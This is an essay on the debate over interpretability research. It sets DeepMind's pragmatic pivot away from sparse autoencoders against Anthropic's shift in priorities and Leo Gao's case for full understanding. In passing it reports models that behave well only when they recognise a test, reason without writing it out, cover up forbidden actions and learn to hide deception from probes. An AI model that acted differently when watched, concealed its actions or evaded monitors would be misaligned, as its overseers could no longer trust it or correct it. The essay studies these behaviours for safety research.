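Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalled learning little in the first half of that year, when the team was mainly trying to improve reconstruction scores. Nobody could say what error would be low enough, or what an autoencoder with that error would be useful for. The team learned more once it tried autoencoders on tasks. The autoencoders did worse than probes and steering when the concept was known in advance, but did well at suggesting unexpected hypotheses. The team therefore cut back its work on them in 2025. By July, when he spoke to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Nanda no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely.

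Nanda and seven colleagues generalised from this experience in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They advise researchers to choose a goal that matters for safety, find a task on today's models that measures progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. The team still welcomes curiosity-driven work, but aims to look for such a task after about two weeks of exploration.

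In the main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. The company's researchers computed a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The figure needs some care because subtracting a direction can have side effects. DeepMind's team itself says a core difficulty is showing that behaviour changed because the model no longer suspected a test.

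Experiments support the team's lower opinion of autoencoders for detecting and steering known concepts. The broader advice also depends on the team's priorities. The team wants results within about ten years and takes seriously the possibility that AI as capable as people will arrive in two to five years. Someone who expected a longer wait could accept all the experimental results and still spend a decade on full reverse-engineering.

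Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly for a complete account of a model in terms of interpretable components and their interactions. Over the past year, it has moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It is also continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

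DeepMind's team stressed disappointing results, while Lindsey starts with growing need. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Because these are changes in the models, the shift would make sense even if decomposition had been going well.

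### The case for continuing to aim at full understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's 2024 study of TopK autoencoders, gave the main reply in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small, possibly misleading clue, whereas a proper debugger can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model may only be pretending to be well behaved. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a new kind of model is about to break it.

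DeepMind's team worries that ambitious research has no reliable measure of progress. Gao replies that measures exist, but they are so demanding that every existing method scores zero, so for now researchers can try to improve on weaker versions. The circuit published in 2022 for the "Mary and John" task contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 in total. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, it does so in models that it trained from scratch to have few connections. Even in those models, a randomly chosen neuron is much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits.

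One test Gao proposed is to replace a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations and check whether the model still performs well. Tigges and colleagues later ran a substitution experiment of this kind, and its results are some evidence for Gao's view that the field could still make progress.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubts that the goal of fully understanding a network makes sense. The commenter argues that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. Other parts of a network can also compensate when a researcher switches one off, so an ablation may not give a clear answer. If Gao would settle for explanations that are more reliable than today's, the commenter sees little difference from the pragmatic approach. This is a strong objection to the goal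 of full understanding but a weaker one to the research, most of which the commenter wants to continue.

Other critics object to choosing projects by their expected use. One commenter replying to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, and complains that in AI safety "everyone sure seems to have given up", though the commenter mainly had other parts of the field in mind. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that if researchers must beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever beats those methods, whether or not it produces understanding. Another commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision*, a long-standing sceptic, makes the opposite complaint, calling the pivot foreseeable and blaming years of overinvestment on a culture of "genius worship" around Olah.

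The most practical argument for patience is that a useful signal can stop working once developers rely on it. If they train a model until a probe no longer detects deception, the model may learn to hide deception from the probe, as happened with written reasoning in Baker and colleagues' experiment. Another commenter on Gao's essay thinks deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause instead. The commenter considers an agenda promising if it could succeed with ten years of effort and a lot of AI labour. AI agents can already do some of that work, and ran the experiments behind Tigges and colleagues' neuron descriptions. DeepMind's team doesn't rule out that ambitious work would succeed with more time, but thinks an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere.
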